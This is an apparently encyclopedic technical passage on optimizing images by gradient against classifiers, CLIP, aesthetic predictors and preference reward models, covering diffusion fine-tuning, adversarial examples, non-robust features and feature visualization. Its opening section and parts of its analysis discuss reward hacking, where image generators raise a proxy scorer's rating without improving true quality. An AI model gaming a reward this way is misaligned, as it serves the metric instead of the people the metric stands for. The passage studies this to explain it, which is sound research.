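# Optimizing generated images by gradient against learned classifiers and aesthetic scorers

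## What it means to optimize an image against a network that scores it

Many neural networks take an image and return a number, such as the probability that the image shows a goldfish or a prediction of how much people will like it. A trained network of this kind is an *evaluator*. Because it is differentiable, one can calculate how a small change to each pixel would change the score, then make the changes that raise it. Researchers do this to find out what a network has learned to detect (feature visualization), to steer an image generator toward a chosen subject while it runs (classifier guidance), and to retrain generators so that their pictures get higher aesthetic or preference ratings.

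The score is a proxy for *intended quality*, which is whatever the evaluator's builders wanted it to measure. This is usually people's considered judgement, for example that an image shows a goldfish or that it is the better of two pictures. Intended quality can't be computed, and asking people is slow and expensive, so builders use evaluators instead. *Exploitation* means raising the score without improving intended quality. When this happens in training, it is usually called reward hacking, which *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) defines as optimizing an imperfect proxy in a way that worsens performance on the true objective.

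### The input gradient and what it costs

A colour image of 512 by 512 pixels is a list of 786,432 numbers. Write $x$ for the list and $s(x)$ for the evaluator's score. The *input gradient* $\nabla_x s(x)$ is the derivative of the score with respect to each of those numbers, and for a small change $\delta$ to the image

$$s(x+\delta) \approx s(x) + \nabla_x s(x)\cdot\delta .$$

Adding a small multiple of the score's gradient with respect to the image raises the score, and repeating this raises it further. Training a network uses the same calculation to adjust its weights, but here the evaluator's weights stay fixed and only the image changes.

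Backpropagation computes the gradient by running the evaluator once, keeping the intermediate values, and applying the chain rule backward from the score to the pixels. One backward pass gives every derivative, whereas nudging each number in the image in turn and rerunning the evaluator would take 786,433 runs. *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015), a survey of such methods, reports that backpropagation takes less than six times as much computation as one evaluation of the function, and typically two or three times as much, however many inputs there are. In the survey's benchmark with 50 variables, the nudging method took about 29 times as long as one evaluation and backpropagation about twice as long. Backpropagation uses more memory because it stores the intermediate values until the backward pass uses them.

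In optimization theory, a zeroth-order oracle returns only a function's value at a point, while a first-order oracle also returns the gradient. *How to Look Inside the Black Box* (2026), a survey of the mathematician Yurii Nesterov's work, makes this distinction but counts both as "black-box" because neither reveals the function's formula. In machine learning, *black-box optimization* usually means that the optimizer gets only scores. The simplest case is *best-of-N*, drawing N images and keeping the one with the highest score. Policy-gradient reinforcement learning is also black-box in this sense, because its gradients are those of the generator's own log-probabilities and the evaluator supplies only a score.

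### The evaluators and their training data

The oldest evaluators in this literature are ImageNet classifiers. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes their training data as photographs from Flickr and other search engines, each labelled by hand with one of 1,000 object categories. The labels record what a photograph shows, not how good it is. A classifier computes 1,000 numbers, called logits, from an image and converts them into probabilities that sum to one. Training raises the probability of the human-assigned label. To use the classifier as an evaluator, one picks a category and takes its logit or log-probability as the score.

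CLIP replaces a classifier's fixed list of categories with free text. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) collected 400 million images from the internet with their accompanying text. They jointly trained an image encoder and a text encoder, which each output a vector called an embedding. In a batch of N pairs, training raises the cosine similarity of the N true pairings and lowers that of the N² − N false ones. The trained model matched the accuracy of a standard ImageNet classifier without using any of ImageNet's 1.28 million training examples. The similarity between an image and a sentence can be used directly as a score, but CLIP has been more important as a basis for other evaluators.

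One of these is the aesthetic predictor from LAION, the organisation that published the LAION-5B image dataset. It is based on people's answers to the question "How much do you like this image on a scale from 1 to 10?" (Schuhmann, 2022, *LAION-Aesthetics*). The answers cover about 176,000 AI-generated images, 15,000 logos, and 250,000 photographs from a photography-contest site. The predictor is a small network that scores an image from its CLIP embedding. Schuhmann's team tried several designs and kept a linear one because its rankings of web images looked best to them, although some alternatives had slightly lower prediction error. In the code in pyiqa, a library of image-quality measures, the predictor has five linear layers with nothing non-linear between them, which is mathematically equivalent to one linear layer. The score therefore depends only on the angle between the image's embedding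 and a single fixed direction, and not on the prompt. The predictor also influenced the generators that people later tuned against it, because the first Stable Diffusion model was trained on the part of LAION-5B that the predictor scored at 5 or higher.

Preference models learn from comparisons instead of ratings. Let $r(c,x)$ be the score of image $x$ for prompt $c$. The model predicts that a person will choose $x_1$ over $x_2$ with probability

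$$P(x_1 \succ x_2 \mid c) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(c,x_1)-r(c,x_2))}},$$

and training raises the probability of the choices people actually made. Only differences between images for the same prompt enter the formula, so the score has no natural zero. An evaluator that learns from human judgements and then serves as a training objective is a *reward model*.

ImageReward, PickScore and HPSv2 all use this formula, and they differ mainly in who chose between the images. In *ImageReward*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) asked trained annotators to rank four to nine images for each of 8,878 user-written prompts, which yielded 136,892 comparisons. They put a small scoring network on top of BLIP, a vision-language network comparable to CLIP, and had to freeze part of BLIP because the model overfitted quickly. PickScore is CLIP trained further on 583,747 choices. In *Pick-a-Pic*, Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues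 (2023) collected these through a web app whose users judged images for prompts they had written themselves. HPSv2 is also a retrained CLIP. In *Human Preference Score v2*, Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023) employed 57 people, who made 798,090 choices over 433,760 images from nine generators and a set of real photographs.

More recent scorers are built on vision-language models, language models that also accept images. *HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025) attaches a small scoring network to Qwen2-VL and trains it on 1.17 million comparisons. It outputs a mean and a spread instead of a single number, so that pairs on which annotators disagree harm training less. Other scorers prompt such a model with a question about the image and use the probability of a particular answer as the score. These scorers also have gradients with respect to their input, but computing them requires a backward pass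 through a much larger network.

To test how closely the scores follow human judgement, Wu and colleagues and Kirstain and colleagues measured the percentage of cases in which various evaluators pick the image that people picked. Hong and colleagues ran a narrower test on 202 pairs in which one image has a visible structural defect, such as a duplicated limb. They measured the percentage of pairs in which the clean image gets the higher score.

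| Evaluator | ImageReward test set | Pick-a-Pic test set | HPSv2 test set | Clean vs. defective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (ViT-H/14) | 57.1 | 60.8 | 65.1 | – |
| LAION aesthetic predictor | 57.4 | 56.8 | 76.8 | 42 |
| ImageReward | 65.1 | 61.1 | 74.0 | 68 |
| PickScore | 62.9 | 70.5 | 79.8 | – |
| HPSv2 | 65.7 | – | 83.3 | 53 |
| One person | 65.3 | 68.0 | 78.1 | – |

Guessing would score 50 on every test set except Pick-a-Pic, where the rule for ties raises it to 56.8. The aesthetic predictor does no better than guessing on one test set but does respectably on the HPSv2 test set, probably because those images come from generators of very unequal quality, which it can tell apart by how attractive the images are, without seeing the prompt. On its own test set, each preference model does about as well as a second person, or better. On defects, the HPSv2 model is indistinguishable from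 guessing, and the aesthetic predictor does somewhat worse than guessing. The defect test has only 202 pairs, which gives a sampling error of about 3.5 points, and the pairs come from a team that was building its own defect detector. These results suggest that an evaluator can agree with people on ordinary comparisons and still miss a kind of flaw that people notice immediately.

### How a diffusion model turns noise into an image

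Most of the generators in this literature are diffusion models. In the standard account, which Ding and Jin (2024), in *Generative Diffusion Modeling*, set out, training starts from a clean image $x_0$ and mixes it with Gaussian noise $\varepsilon$:

$$x_t = a_t\,x_0 + b_t\,\varepsilon, \qquad a_t^2+b_t^2=1 .$$

The step number $t$ runs from 1 to $T$. Along the way $a_t$, the weight on the image, falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 and $b_t$, the weight on the noise, rises to nearly 1, so that $x_T$ is practically pure noise. A network $\epsilon_\theta$ with weights $\theta$ takes the noisy image, the step number and usually a text prompt, and learns to predict the noise in the mixture. Rearranging the equation turns that prediction into an estimate of the clean image:

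$$\hat x_0 = \frac{1}{a_t}\big(x_t-b_t\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\big) .$$

When the input is very noisy, the network's estimate of the clean image is blurry, because many different images could have produced the same noisy input and the network's best guess is roughly their average.

Generation runs in the other direction. The sampler draws $x_T$ at random. At each step it predicts the noise, forms $\hat x_0$, and moves to a slightly cleaner image:

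$$x_{t-1} = a_{t-1}\,\hat x_0 + \sqrt{b_{t-1}^2-\sigma_t^2}\;\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t) + \sigma_t\,\varepsilon' ,$$

where $\varepsilon'$ is fresh noise and $\sigma_t$ sets how much of it goes in. The original sampler, DDPM, adds some at each step. A later one, DDIM, can set $\sigma_t$ to zero, and then nothing random happens after the first draw: the same starting noise and the same prompt always give the same image. Stable Diffusion and similar models run the whole process on a compressed version of the image, called a latent, which a decoder network turns into pixels at the end.

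Up to a scaling factor, the predicted noise is the gradient of the log-density of noisy images, $\nabla_{x_t}\log p_t(x_t) \approx -\epsilon_\theta/b_t$, so another gradient can be added to it. (The literature calls this gradient the "score function", which is unrelated to an evaluator's score.) An evaluator trained on finished images provides little useful information early in denoising. Xu and colleagues tracked ImageReward's score for $\hat x_0$ over 40 denoising steps. Every image scored low up to step 15, and the scores separated good results from bad only from about step 30.

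### Four things to optimize

The most direct approach is to optimize the pixels themselves, without a generator. One starts from noise or an existing picture, adds a multiple of the gradient of the score with respect to the pixels, and repeats. Each new image requires a new run.

Classifier guidance leaves the generator unchanged and alters the sampling path by adding the evaluator's gradient at each denoising step. Here too, the extra computation is needed for every image. Xu and colleagues point out that the method needs a classifier trained on noisy intermediate images, whereas people can only say which picture they prefer once the noise is gone. Preference models therefore can't be used with it directly.

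A less obvious option is to optimize the starting noise. With a deterministic sampler, the finished image is a function $G_\theta(x_T)$ of the starting noise $x_T$, so one can differentiate $s(G_\theta(x_T))$ with respect to $x_T$ and search for noise that produces a high-scoring image. This search too starts over for every image, and it takes a lot of computation because each update requires a full sampling run and a backward pass through all of it. Best-of-N often searches over the same variable without using the gradient. Kirstain and colleagues varied the starting noise and the wording around the prompt, used PickScore to select among the results, and found that people preferred the selected image to the generator's ordinary output 71.4% of the time.

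The remaining target is the generator's weights, $\theta$. They are optimized once, during training, and generating each image afterwards takes the same compute as before. But if training exploits an error in the scorer, the resulting flaw can appear in every image the generator makes, whereas pixel optimization would spoil only one. *Reward backpropagation* trains the generator by passing the reward model's input gradient back through the sampling steps into $\theta$. Xu and colleagues' ReFL works this way, as does DRaFT, which Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2024) describe in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*.

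### The evaluator's gradient and the policy gradient

Reinforcement learning can train the same weights toward the same reward $r$ without differentiating the reward model. For an image $x = G_\theta(z)$, where $z$ stands for all the random draws in sampling, reward backpropagation computes

$$\nabla_\theta\, r(G_\theta(z)) = \left(\frac{\partial G_\theta(z)}{\partial\theta}\right)^{\!\top}\nabla_x r(x),$$

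and the last factor is the evaluator's input gradient. A policy gradient begins from the average reward $\int p_\theta(x)\,r(x)\,dx$, where $p_\theta$ is the distribution of the generator's images. Since $\nabla_\theta p_\theta = p_\theta\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta$, the derivative of that average is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_\theta}\big[\,r(x)\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(x)\,\big].$$

The reward enters only as a multiplier. Images with high rewards become more probable, and a person typing in ratings could replace the evaluator without any change to the algorithm. Xu and colleagues argued in 2023 that diffusion models could not use this approach because they give no likelihood for a finished image. DDPO, a method from the same year, avoids this problem by treating every denoising step as a separate decision. When $\sigma_t$ is above zero, each step is a draw from a Gaussian, so its log-probability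 is easy to write down, and the sum over steps replaces $\log p_\theta(x)$. Ding and Jin therefore classify DDPO as "gradient-free", since it needs no gradient of the reward, although its update rule uses gradients of the log-probabilities.

If the backward pass runs through the entire sampling path, the two formulas have the same average, so with unlimited samples they would push the weights in the same direction. But one formula gets only a single number from each image, while the other gets a derivative for every pixel. Clark and colleagues found DRaFT far more sample-efficient than DDPO, as one would expect from this difference.

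Either kind of training can include a *KL penalty*, a cost for moving the generator's output distribution away from that of the original model $p_0$. Training then maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_\theta}[r(x)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p_\theta\,\|\,p_0),\qquad \mathrm{KL}(p_\theta\,\|\,p_0)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_\theta}\!\left[\log\frac{p_\theta(x)}{p_0(x)}\right],$$

with $\beta$ setting the price. For a diffusion model the calculation is usually done step by step: if both models add the same noise $\sigma_t$, the divergence for one step is the squared distance between their predicted means divided by $2\sigma_t^2$. The penalty limits how far the generator can drift in pursuit of reward, but it contains no information about which high-scoring images are good ones. It also needs a distribution to work on, and a single image under pixel optimization doesn't have one. There the restraint has to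 come from an *image prior*, which can be anything that keeps the optimization near realistic images, from a penalty on jagged pixels to a full generative model.

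## Why the gradient of an evaluator leads to its errors

An adversarial example is an image that someone has altered, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that a network misclassifies it. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took a correctly classified image $x$ and a wrong label $l$, and looked for a small change $r$ that would make the network output $l$. To find it they minimized

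$$c\,|r| + \mathrm{loss}(x+r,\,l)$$

while keeping every pixel value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the probability of $l$ rises, so the search follows the classifier's input gradient and pays a penalty for the size of the change. On AlexNet, an ImageNet classifier, this turned randomly chosen photographs into "ostriches" with a typical change of 0.0065 per value.

Random changes of similar size to adversarial ones have almost no effect. One small network misclassified every handwritten digit after an adversarial change of about 0.06 per value, and none after random noise of 0.1. Even with noise of size 1, which made the digits hardly readable to people, accuracy was 51%. Adversarial changes can also cause errors in networks they were not computed against. When Szegedy and colleagues trained two networks on separate halves of the data, changes of size 0.1 computed against one network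 made the other misclassify 43% of test digits, compared with 2.7% for random noise of that size. The weaknesses must therefore depend partly on the data or the task, not only on one network's weights.

### Tiny changes to many pixels

Szegedy and colleagues suspected that adversarial examples sit in rare pockets, scattered so densely that there is one near almost every image. A year later Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed a simpler account that needs no pockets and applies to shallow models too. Take a linear evaluator, $s(x)=w\cdot x$, and let each of the image's $d$ values change by at most $\varepsilon$. The score rises most if every value moves by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign:

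$$s(x+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)) - s(x) = \varepsilon\sum_i |w_i| = \varepsilon\, m\, d ,$$

where $m$ is the average size of a weight. The gain grows in proportion to $d$, although no single value moves by more than $\varepsilon$.

In a 512 by 512 colour image, $d$ is 786,432. One brightness level in an ordinary image file is 1/255 of the full range, a change too small to see. Moving every value one level in the direction that raises the score adds $786{,}432\,m/255$, or about $3{,}084\,m$, as much as switching 3,084 values of average weight from their minimum to their maximum. If the directions are random, the contributions mostly cancel, and with weights of equal size the score typically changes by about $3.5\,m$.

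For a real network, the fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues replaces $w$ with the input gradient and takes a single step. With a step of 0.25 per value, the error rate of a linear classifier that tells 3s from 7s rose from 1.6% to 99%. A multi-layer network misclassified 89.4% of digits after such a step, with an average confidence of 97.6%. The wrong answers persisted over a wide range of $\varepsilon$ along the same direction, which fits the linear account better than the idea that errors lie in isolated pockets.

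Deep networks are not linear. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the linearity assumption by computing the linear pieces that make up a network's output along a line through image space. The original image and its adversarial version lay on different pieces, and there were more pieces along the gradient-sign direction than along random ones. This rules out the literal version of the account, in which one linear formula holds all the way to the adversarial example. But a gradient step only needs the score to keep mostly rising from piece to piece, and the success rates above suggest that it usually does.

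The account also seems to predict that larger images are easier to attack, though this doesn't necessarily follow, because ordinary differences between images add up over the same pixels. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) tested the prediction in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* by shrinking high-resolution pictures to several smaller sizes and attacking several kinds of network at each size. The distortion needed for a fixed success rate fell steadily as resolution rose. They could not determine whether the cause is the geometry of high-dimensional data or the architecture of the networks.

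### What the gradient saves

Suppose the total length of the step is fixed, instead of the change to each pixel. If $g$ is the gradient of a linear evaluator, a step of length $\ell$ along $g$ raises the score by $\ell\,\|g\|$. A step of length $\ell$ in a random direction changes it by $\ell\,\|g\|\cos\varphi$, where $\varphi$ is the angle between that direction and $g$. In $d$ dimensions, $\cos\varphi$ has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt d$, which is 1/887 here, so nearly all random directions are almost perpendicular to the gradient.

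The best of 1,000 random steps is about 3.2 standard deviations above average, so it gains only about 0.4% as much as the gradient step. It is better to use the 1,000 scores to measure how steeply the score changes along each of 1,000 perpendicular directions, then step along the sum of those directions, weighted by the measured slopes. This recovers the part of the gradient that lies in those directions. For $k$ randomly chosen directions, that part has about $\sqrt{k/d}$ of the gradient's full length.

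| Method | Scores needed | Gain, as a share of the gradient step's |
|---|---|---|
| One random step | 1 | ±0.1% (typical) |
| Best of 1,000 random steps | 1,000 | 0.4% |
| Best of 1,000,000 random steps | 1,000,000 | 0.5% |
| Combining slopes along 1,000 directions | 1,001 | 3.6% |
| Combining slopes along 196,608 directions | 196,609 | 50% |
| Nudging every value in turn | 786,433 | 100% |

The last row is the nudging method described earlier, called finite differences, which recovers the whole gradient in $d+1$ queries. The result is exact for a linear evaluator, and for a smooth one the error shrinks with the size of the nudge. Anything the gradient of a smooth evaluator reveals can therefore be worked out from enough of its scores, but backpropagation gets the gradient with far less computation. Backpropagation takes at most six times the computation of one evaluation, and even at that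 limit it uses about 130,000 times less than finite differences.

This equivalence depends on precise scores. If the evaluator rounds them, small nudges may not change the score, and if it only reports which of two images is better, each query yields a single bit. How much the gradient helps also depends on how many numbers the search varies. Stable Diffusion's latent for a 512 by 512 image has 16,384 values, and a random step in that latent typically gains 1/128 as much as a gradient step.

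### How small mistakes come to dominate a step

None of this explains why the gradient should point toward errors in particular. Write $q(x)$ for intended quality and suppose, for the sake of argument, that it also changes smoothly with the image. Let $u$ be the direction in which quality rises fastest, and $\theta$ the angle between $u$ and the evaluator's gradient. Then

$$g = \|g\|\,(\cos\theta\; u + \sin\theta\; e),$$

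where $e$ is perpendicular to $u$. A small move along $e$ raises the score and leaves quality where it was, so $e$ is the error part. Of the score gained by a gradient step, a share $\cos^2\theta$ comes from the quality part and $\sin^2\theta$ from the error part.

At an angle of 10°, only 3% of the gain is error. At 45° it is half, and at 80° it is 97%. An angle of 80° is still a much closer match than chance would produce, since its cosine of 0.17 is 154 standard deviations above the mean for random directions.

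Many tiny mistakes can together produce such an angle. Suppose an evaluator has the correct sensitivity of 1 along the quality direction, but a sensitivity of 0.01 along each of the 786,431 perpendicular directions, where it should be zero. These mistakes have a combined length of 0.01 × √786,431, or about 8.9. The angle is then 84°, and 98.7% of the score gained by a gradient step is error. Reducing every mistake to 0.001 lowers the angle to 42°, but 44% of the gain is still error.

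A test set would hardly show this, because real photographs differ in relatively few ways. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, estimated that photographs of one ImageNet category vary along roughly 20 dimensions out of 150,528. If test images varied equally along the quality direction and 19 others, the scores of the evaluator with mistakes of 0.01 would correlate with quality at 0.999. The numbers in this example are invented, but it shows how an evaluator can be nearly perfect on ordinary images while its gradient is nearly all error.

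Salvatore and colleagues also measured the variety of images that a network accepts. They started from random noise, followed the gradient until a classifier gave a category more than 90% probability, and repeated this many times. For a standard ImageNet classifier, the accepted images varied along more than 130,000 dimensions. For CLIP, on which PickScore and the aesthetic predictor depend, they required a similarity of 0.6 between image and caption, about twice what real photographs usually get. The images that met this threshold varied along more than 135,000 dimensions, and a caption of random letters worked just as well as a meaningful one. Part of this variety must come from the random starting points, which shows that following the gradient from almost any noise can produce an accepted image while leaving most of the noise in place.

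Random search has the same problem. In the linear case, a random step that happens to raise the score has, on average, the same ratio of quality gain to score gain as the gradient step, though both gains are smaller. Following the gradient therefore exploits the evaluator faster, but doesn't reduce the quality gained per point of score. Choosing among a generator's own samples is different, because these vary in fewer and mostly realistic ways. The first gradient steps also do little harm, since quality rises slightly whenever $\theta$ is below 90°. The damage comes later, when the movement along $e$ is large enough to see and the first-order formula no longer describes the change in quality.

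### Errors that predict the right label

So far, $e$ has looked like noise that the evaluator picked up by accident. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that much of it is information. They define a feature as any function $f$ of the image that returns a number. With labels $y=\pm1$, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label, and robustly useful if it still does after an adversary has changed the image by a small $\delta$:

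$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\,f(x)\,]\ge\rho>0, \qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta}\; y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma>0 .$$

A non-robust feature meets the first condition but not the second. Ordinary training rewards a classifier for using any useful feature, whether or not people can see it.

A calculation similar to their theoretical model, with two classes and Gaussian features, shows why such features dominate the gradient. Let a visible feature average +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1. Let a faint one average +0.01 and −0.01, with a standard deviation of 0.005. The visible feature alone gives the right class 84% of the time and the faint one 98%. The best possible classifier weights each feature by its mean divided by its variance, here 1 and 400, so its gradient points almost exactly along the faint feature. A typical member of the first class scores 1 + 4 = 5.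 Lowering the faint feature by 0.02 changes the score to 1 − 4 = −3, which flips the classification even though the visible feature is unchanged and the classifier is optimal for this data.

In their main experiment, Ilyas and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. They altered each training image imperceptibly so that a standard classifier assigned it to another category, then relabelled it to match. To a person, the resulting training set looks mislabelled. They trained a new classifier on it and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs. When they had picked the new categories at random, the new classifier was right 63.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. In a harsher version, they swapped categories by a fixed rule, so that the visible content of the training images was consistently paired with the wrong label, and the new classifier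 was still right 43.7% of the time. It can only have learned to do this from the imperceptible changes, which must therefore contain patterns that occur in real photographs of those categories.

In photographs, the faint pattern does accompany the label, so an evaluator that ignored it would predict labels less well. Relying on the pattern becomes an error when an optimizer adds it to an image without the object it normally accompanies. If a faint texture is typical of goldfish photographs, adding it to a picture of a dog raises the goldfish score without adding a goldfish. Because people judge the intended quality, the direction that adds the pattern is still part of the evaluator's error. But more data of the same kind would not remove it, because the evaluator has learned the data correctly. Removing it takes a further constraint, such as adversarial training, which trains a classifier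 on altered images with their original labels. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) asks whether predictive patterns that people can't perceive are real aspects of the world or artefacts.

### Bugs as well as features

Gabriel Goh's *Robust Feature Leakage* showed that visible features can leak into the perturbations and account for a little of the accuracy in the random version of the experiment. Ilyas and colleagues answered that the fixed-rule version controls for this, because its visible features point to the wrong class.

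Other objections were to the definition. Goh (2019) pointed out in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* that a useful robust feature combined with a useless fragile one also meets the definition. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, called it vacuous because every robust feature has a non-robust counterpart that agrees with it on all real data. Ilyas and colleagues conceded that the formal definition is too loose, but replied that a new classifier could not have learned to recognize real photographs from features that meet only the formal definition.

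Nakkiran also constructed adversarial examples that contain no such features. At each step he changed the image to push one network toward the wrong class while keeping ten other networks, with the same design and training data, on the right class. The resulting examples fooled their target 98.6% of the time but a freshly trained network only 0.8% of the time, whereas ordinary gradient attacks fooled a freshly trained network 52.1% of the time. When he repeated the mislabelled-data experiment with his examples, the new classifier got 2.5% of ordinary photographs right. These perturbations were specific to one network's weights. Ilyas and colleagues accepted the result and said they had never claimed features were the only cause.

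Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) later objected, in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, that non-robust features are shortcuts that help with only one kind of training. They trained four kinds of network on datasets containing only robust or only non-robust features, and expressed accuracy as a fraction of what the same method achieves with ordinary images. On Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, non-robust features gave 0.65 for a normal classifier but 0.14 for a diffusion model and 0.07 for contrastive learning, while robust features gave 0.78 or more in all three cases. However, the researchers had extracted the features from a normal classifier, so it is not surprising that these suited normal classifiers best.

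Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) replicated the mislabelled-data experiment in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, with accuracies of 62.0% and 33.4%, and then measured how common each kind of weakness is. For every successful attack on a network, they checked whether it also changed the output of four copies trained from different random starts. If the copies' outputs barely changed, they counted the attack as using a bug. Bugs made up about 40% of successful attacks with changes of up to 3/255 per value, 14.5% at 5/255 and 0.2% at 8/255. Bugs are also fragile. After random flips, crops, rotations and colour shifts, 86% of images deliberately made to exploit bugs went back to their original label, compared with 4.5% for ordinary attacks. People who optimize images for a high score usually allow changes larger than 8/255, so if the trend continues, they will mostly be exploiting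 features.

Non-robust features may be unreliable even without an optimizer. *Natural Jammers* (2026) identifies unmodified test photographs on which these features mislead standard classifiers. Adversarially trained classifiers do better on these photographs.

Another recent explanation concerns how networks store information. A layer can represent more features than it has dimensions if their directions overlap slightly, which is called superposition. Activating one feature then slightly activates others with overlapping directions, an effect called interference. An attacker can add small amounts of many unrelated features whose interference adds up on the target. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, found that small models with more superposition were easier to attack, and that adversarial training reduced superposition. They reinterpret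 the mislabelled-data result as showing that a new network can learn from the perturbations because they are mixtures of useful features that interfere with one another. In a real image classifier, they could test only whether robustness affects superposition, using an indirect measure.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, derived the best attack on a small artificial network from the overlaps between its features. Gradient search found attacks that closely matched it, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.92. The share of attacks that transferred between separately trained networks rose from 5% to 98% as the networks' feature overlaps became more alike. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient but not necessary to make a network vulnerable.

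Researchers have not agreed on a single explanation. For someone optimizing images, the explanations differ in whether a second evaluator would share the first one's errors. Errors that come from quirks of one set of weights rarely transfer to another evaluator, whereas errors that come from predictive features or similar patterns of interference often do. A second evaluator with similar training may therefore give a high score to the same bad image.

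## Feature visualization: optimizing pixels directly

Feature visualization produces a picture that shows what some part of a network responds to. The usual method, *activation maximization*, starts from random noise and repeats one step:

$$x \leftarrow x + \eta\,\nabla_x a(x).$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size and $a(x)$ is the value to increase, which can be the activation of one neuron, the total activation of a channel (a neuron's copies at every position in the image), or the logit of a category. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) uses 1,000 steps, and *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) uses 2,560.

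Searching for photographs that activate the neuron can leave it unclear what the neuron responds to. If it is active on photographs of trains, and those photographs always contain rails too, it could be responding to either. Olah and colleagues argue that optimization separates what causes the activation from what merely accompanies it.

"Feature Visualization" reports that raising a category's logit produced better pictures than raising its probability. One possible reason is that an optimizer can raise the probability by removing evidence for other categories, without adding anything that resembles the category itself. The paper also suggests that the conversion from logits to probabilities may simply be hard to optimize through.

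### What comes out without constraints

If nothing constrains the pixels, the result usually looks like coloured static. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (Yosinski, Clune and colleagues, 2015) describes such images as a collection of "hacks": extreme pixel values, structured high-frequency patterns (which change over a few pixels), and copies of a motif with no overall arrangement.

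Even a linear evaluator can produce the extreme pixel values, because each value moves in the direction of its weight's sign until it reaches the end of its range, however small the weight. Something similar happens in real networks. Yosinski and colleagues point out that the gradient is rarely zero anywhere, so pixels far from the main object also change, each adding a little to the activation.

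The high frequencies need a different explanation. There are two candidates, and both could be right. Olah and colleagues attribute the high frequencies to the layers that reduce an image's resolution by skipping or merging positions, because backpropagation through such a layer leaves a checkerboard pattern in the gradient. Yosinski and colleagues tentatively trace them to the fact that photographs have much more energy at low frequencies than at high ones. In the first layer of the networks they measured, the five edge filters with the lowest frequencies had an average activation of 90, and the five with the highest had 5.4. For the next layer to use both low and high frequencies, its weights on the high-frequency filters probably have to be larger. Backpropagation multiplies the gradient by those same weights, which would amplify its high frequencies.

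Newer networks have the same problem. *Probing the Probes* (2025) reports high-frequency artifacts from naive optimization and uses the 2017 recipe of Olah and colleagues to suppress them.

### Fooling images, with and without the gradient

A *fooling image* is one that people can't recognize but that a classifier assigns to a category with high confidence. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) made such images for AlexNet in three ways in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*. One of these, gradient ascent on the pixels, produced mostly unrecognizable pictures and reached 99.99% confidence for each of 20 example categories.

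The other two methods were black-box and used an evolutionary algorithm that kept the best image for each of the 1,000 ImageNet categories. The algorithm repeatedly picked one of these images, changed it at random, ran AlexNet on the result, and replaced the stored image for any category in which the new one scored higher. This worked poorly when the algorithm changed individual pixel values. After 20,000 generations the median confidence was 21.59%, although 45 categories had images at 99% or more.

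Evolution worked much better with a different image encoding, in which a small network computes each pixel's colour from its coordinates, using functions such as sines and Gaussians. A single mutation to this network can alter the whole picture in an orderly way, for example by making it symmetrical or repeating a stripe. After only 5,000 generations, the median confidence was 88.11%, compared with AlexNet's median of 86.7% on real photographs that it classifies correctly.

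So finding a classifier's errors doesn't require the gradient. The gradient provided a way to search pixel by pixel, where random steps gain very little. Black-box search made up most of the difference once the encoding let it change many pixels together. The comparison is rough because Nguyen and colleagues gave the methods unequal amounts of computation and ran gradient ascent on far fewer categories.

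The evolved patterns often contain a feature that distinguishes the category. The "starfish" has orange on blue, and the "baseball" has red stitching on white. Many patterns repeat one element, and deleting some of the copies usually lowered confidence a little. AlexNet apparently scores parts and textures whether or not they form one object.

Visitors to the website PicBreeder have evolved recognizable objects with the same encoding by choosing the pictures they like, so the encoding itself does not explain the unrecognizable results. With AlexNet as the evaluator instead of people, evolution mostly produced patterns that contain a category's distinguishing marks.

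Nguyen and colleagues also tested whether a second network would make the same errors. Of the images they evolved against one ImageNet classifier, 64.4% got the same label from a network with the same design trained from a different random start, but only 6.1% got at least 99% confidence from both. About 19% kept their label between AlexNet and GoogLeNet, which have different designs. When they evolved images to raise the average confidence of three differently designed networks, that average still reached at least 90% in 231 categories, and the median across all categories was 65.2%.

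Retraining a classifier with fooling images as an extra category helped on ImageNet but not on handwritten digits. After 15 rounds of retraining on digits, evolution still produced images that the last network classified with a median confidence of 99.15%. On ImageNet, one round lowered the median from 88.1% to 11.7%, but the retrained network also put 45 of 70 recognizable PicBreeder images into the new category. It had learned to detect the style of the encoding, which is easy to tell apart from photographs, so it might still be fooled by images in another style.

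### Smoothing the image and moving it about

The simplest remedies penalize what real images seldom contain. Yosinski and colleagues follow each gradient step with a clean-up operation $r$:

$$x \leftarrow r\big(x+\eta\,\nabla_x a(x)\big).$$

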